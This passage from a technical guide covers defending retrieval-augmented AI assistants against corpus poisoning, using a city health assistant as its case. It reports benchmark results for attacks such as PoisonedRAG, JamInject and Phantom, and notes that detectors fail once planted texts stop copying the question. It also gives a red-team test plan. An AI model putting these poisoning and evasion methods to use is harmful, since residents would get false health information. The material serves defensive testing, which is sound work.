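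Searching for fresh evidence on each candidate answer is an important part of ShieldRAG's defence when an attacker plants several texts. Wei and colleagues planted five texts per question, made by a mixture of methods, and tested the system with and without some of its parts. The full system had an attack success rate of 5% on Natural Questions. The rate rose to 22% when the system searched for evidence on only one candidate answer, and to 19% when the second search could return passages from the first.

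Testing a defence by removing one layer can still mislead if the layers affect one another. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tests all eight combinations of three layers on questions about UK building rules. The layers filtered documents by provenance, checked a graph of extracted facts and compared each answer with its cited evidence. Without any of them, attacks that planted five passages per question succeeded on 33 of 150 questions.

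Six of the seven defended combinations met the target for low attack success. But the four that included the answer checker did so by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and they lost up to 74 percentage points of clean accuracy. In the main test, the checker never found a contradiction, only answers it could not confirm. Provenance filtering caused no measurable loss of clean accuracy, but the layers interacted so strongly that each one's contribution could not be isolated.

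In a follow-up test, the provenance filter excluded a genuine amendment, but the amendment's wording still reached the model for 14 of 16 questions through summaries stored in the fact graph. Planted text also reached the model this way. If the health assistant's gate holds a page, the operator also has to keep that page out of summaries and stored answers.

Faulty connections between layers can cause failures too. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), a test of defences for the stored memories of AI agents, stacking four defences cut one off from the data. It failed on every question until the researchers fixed it. The fault caused a visible crash, but a silent fault could have been mistaken for a valid result.

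### Many attacks against many defences

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 attacks against seven defences. The table gives some of its results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then accuracy under attack.

| Attack | No defence | Filter for unnatural text | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
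|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% / 27% | 60% / 27% | 31% / 43% | 5% / 68% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, with more persuasive texts | 88% / 4% | 89% / 4% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 70% |
| JamInject, which aims to cause refusals | 85% / 15% | 85% / 15% | 53% / 42% | 1% / 75% |
| Phantom, which aims to cause refusals after a trigger word | 0% / 99% | 4% / 96% | 14% / 84% | 0% / 82% |

TrustRAG did best. It filters out clusters of similar passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge. The filter for unnatural text hardly helped, because planted texts can be fluent. The Phantom attack failed even without a defence, so its row mainly shows how much the defences reduce accuracy, which fell from 99% to 82% with TrustRAG.

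Adding correct documents also cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions, from 62% to 11% with a medium number of documents and to 3% with a large number. The city could publish its closing date on several pages, though somebody who hacked its site might be able to change them all.

TrustRAG's results may depend on how researchers write the planted texts. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, compared ten defences on the same passages. When they made planted medical texts as long as ordinary ones, the share that TrustRAG's filtering stage missed rose from 0% to 83%.

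Another clue is that planted texts often contain the target question word for word. Kumar and Sahaym built a detector that does little more than look for the question. On the original PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, it missed none. After they removed the copied question, it missed 88%. The same change raised the miss rate of a published filter, also called RAGuard but unrelated to the system above, from 19% to 76%. At least eight of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used planted texts with this clue. Twelve of the 21 did not report how often the defence wrongly flagged good documents at the setting it would use in practice.

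### A test plan for the health assistant

The operator should run these tests on a private copy of the index, with answers that staff have confirmed:

1. Test all eight combinations of the three defences, including none and all three, and check in the logs that each one ran.
2. For each question, plant zero, one, two, three and five passages that make the same false claim in different words.
3. Explain the defences to the testers who write the planted passages, and let them revise the passages after each attempt.
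4. Put false text on copies of trusted pages, including the city's notice and a section of the newspaper's site where readers can post.
5. Add genuine updates, such as the move from 30 June to 15 June, and measure how long the assistant takes to give the new date.
6. Ask about facts that only one source reports, such as a vaccine shortage mentioned on the clinic's blog.

With 100 questions, the first two steps alone produce 8 × 5 × 100 = 4,000 answers. Even if no attack succeeds on 100 questions, the true success rate could be nearly 4%.

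Testing with different numbers of planted passages matters because defences weaken at different rates as the number grows. In Wei and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, attacks on RobustRAG succeeded 15% of the time with one planted passage and 58% with five. For TrustRAG, the rate rose from 3% to 13%. Testing against informed attackers also matters because they can succeed more often. On HotpotQA, the success rate of attacks on ShieldRAG rose from 20% to 27% when the attacker knew its filter's thresholds and could rewrite the passages ten times per question.

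### How each number can mislead

The operator should report five measures for every combination:

| Measure | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|
| Attack success among questions where planted text was retrieved | It leaves out attacks stopped before retrieval, and refusals can lower it |
| Clean accuracy | An undefended system may score highest, and easy questions can hide failures on single-source facts |
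| Abstention | A low rate may mean confident wrong answers, and a high rate may reflect poor evidence |
| Delay before indexing | A short median can hide a few long waits, and rejected genuine pages may not count |
| Cost per question | Refusals make it look cheap, and it may omit reviewers' time |

The first measure can even make a useful gate look harmful. Suppose testers attack 100 questions. Without a gate, the system retrieves planted text for 80 of them and 40 attacks succeed, a rate of 50%. With the gate, it retrieves planted text for only 10, but these attacks are the best disguised and 8 succeed. The rate rises to 80%, although successful attacks have fallen from 40 to 8. The operator therefore needs to report how often the system retrieved planted text and how many attacks succeeded overall.

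*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) counts an attack as successful whenever at least one planted document is retrieved. By that definition, the same gate would cut attack success from 80% to 10%. Readers can't compare rates from different studies without checking how each one defines success.

The operator should measure abstention separately for attacked and ordinary questions. The assistant may be right to refuse to choose between two conflicting dates, but it shouldn't refuse a question about the clinic's undisputed opening hours. The operator should also check what the assistant repeats in answers scored as correct. In the building-rules study, the model repeated invented amendment notices in all 18 answers where they were tested, and the scoring often marked those answers as correct because they still contained the right value.

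The operator should report the median delay, the longest delay and the number of genuine updates rejected. It should also report the cost, including staff time as well as the price of model calls. ShieldRAG averages nine calls per question and takes almost five times as long as an undefended system. If the assistant answers 500 questions a day, the 40 minutes a day that staff spend reviewing held pages add about five seconds of staff time per question.

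### Settings for three kinds of question

The health assistant doesn't need every defence for every question. The operator can choose which one decides the answer:

| Kind of question | Example | What decides | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fact | When does the programme end? | A named trusted source | Protection from an error in that source |
| Disputed claim | Are the vaccination sites accessible? | Agreement between independent origins | Speed, and often a definite answer |
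| Urgent official change | Has the closing date moved? | The gate and a phone call | Immediate updates, and staff time |

The assistant answers the routine question from the city's notice alone, which takes only one model call. If the notice is wrong, the answer will be too, so staff should occasionally check the notice against the health department's own records.

For the question about accessibility, the assistant answers from each passage separately, then groups the answers by origin. If the newspaper sent a reporter who found steps at one entrance, that report and the residents' posts count as two origins, and the assistant can state the problem as fact. If only forum accounts mention steps, it reports that the city describes its sites as accessible but some residents disagree. An attacker could get a false complaint mentioned this way, though only as a claim from the forum.

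When the new notice moves the date from 30 June to 15 June, the gate holds it while an on-call employee phones the health department. Meanwhile, the assistant gives residents both dates and advises them to go by the earlier one. The operator has to pay for someone to be on call at weekends, and a few residents may make an unnecessary early trip.

The operator should decide in advance which facts belong to each kind. If the assistant treated any conflict between pages as a dispute, an attacker could make a routine fact seem disputed by posting a false closing date on the forum. The assistant would then stop giving residents a clear answer, even if nobody believed the false date.

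Separating the questions also reduces the number of model calls. If 5% of questions involve disputed claims and need 11 calls each, while the rest need one, the average is 0.05 × 11 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.5 calls per question. Running the agreement check on every question would take 11 calls each.
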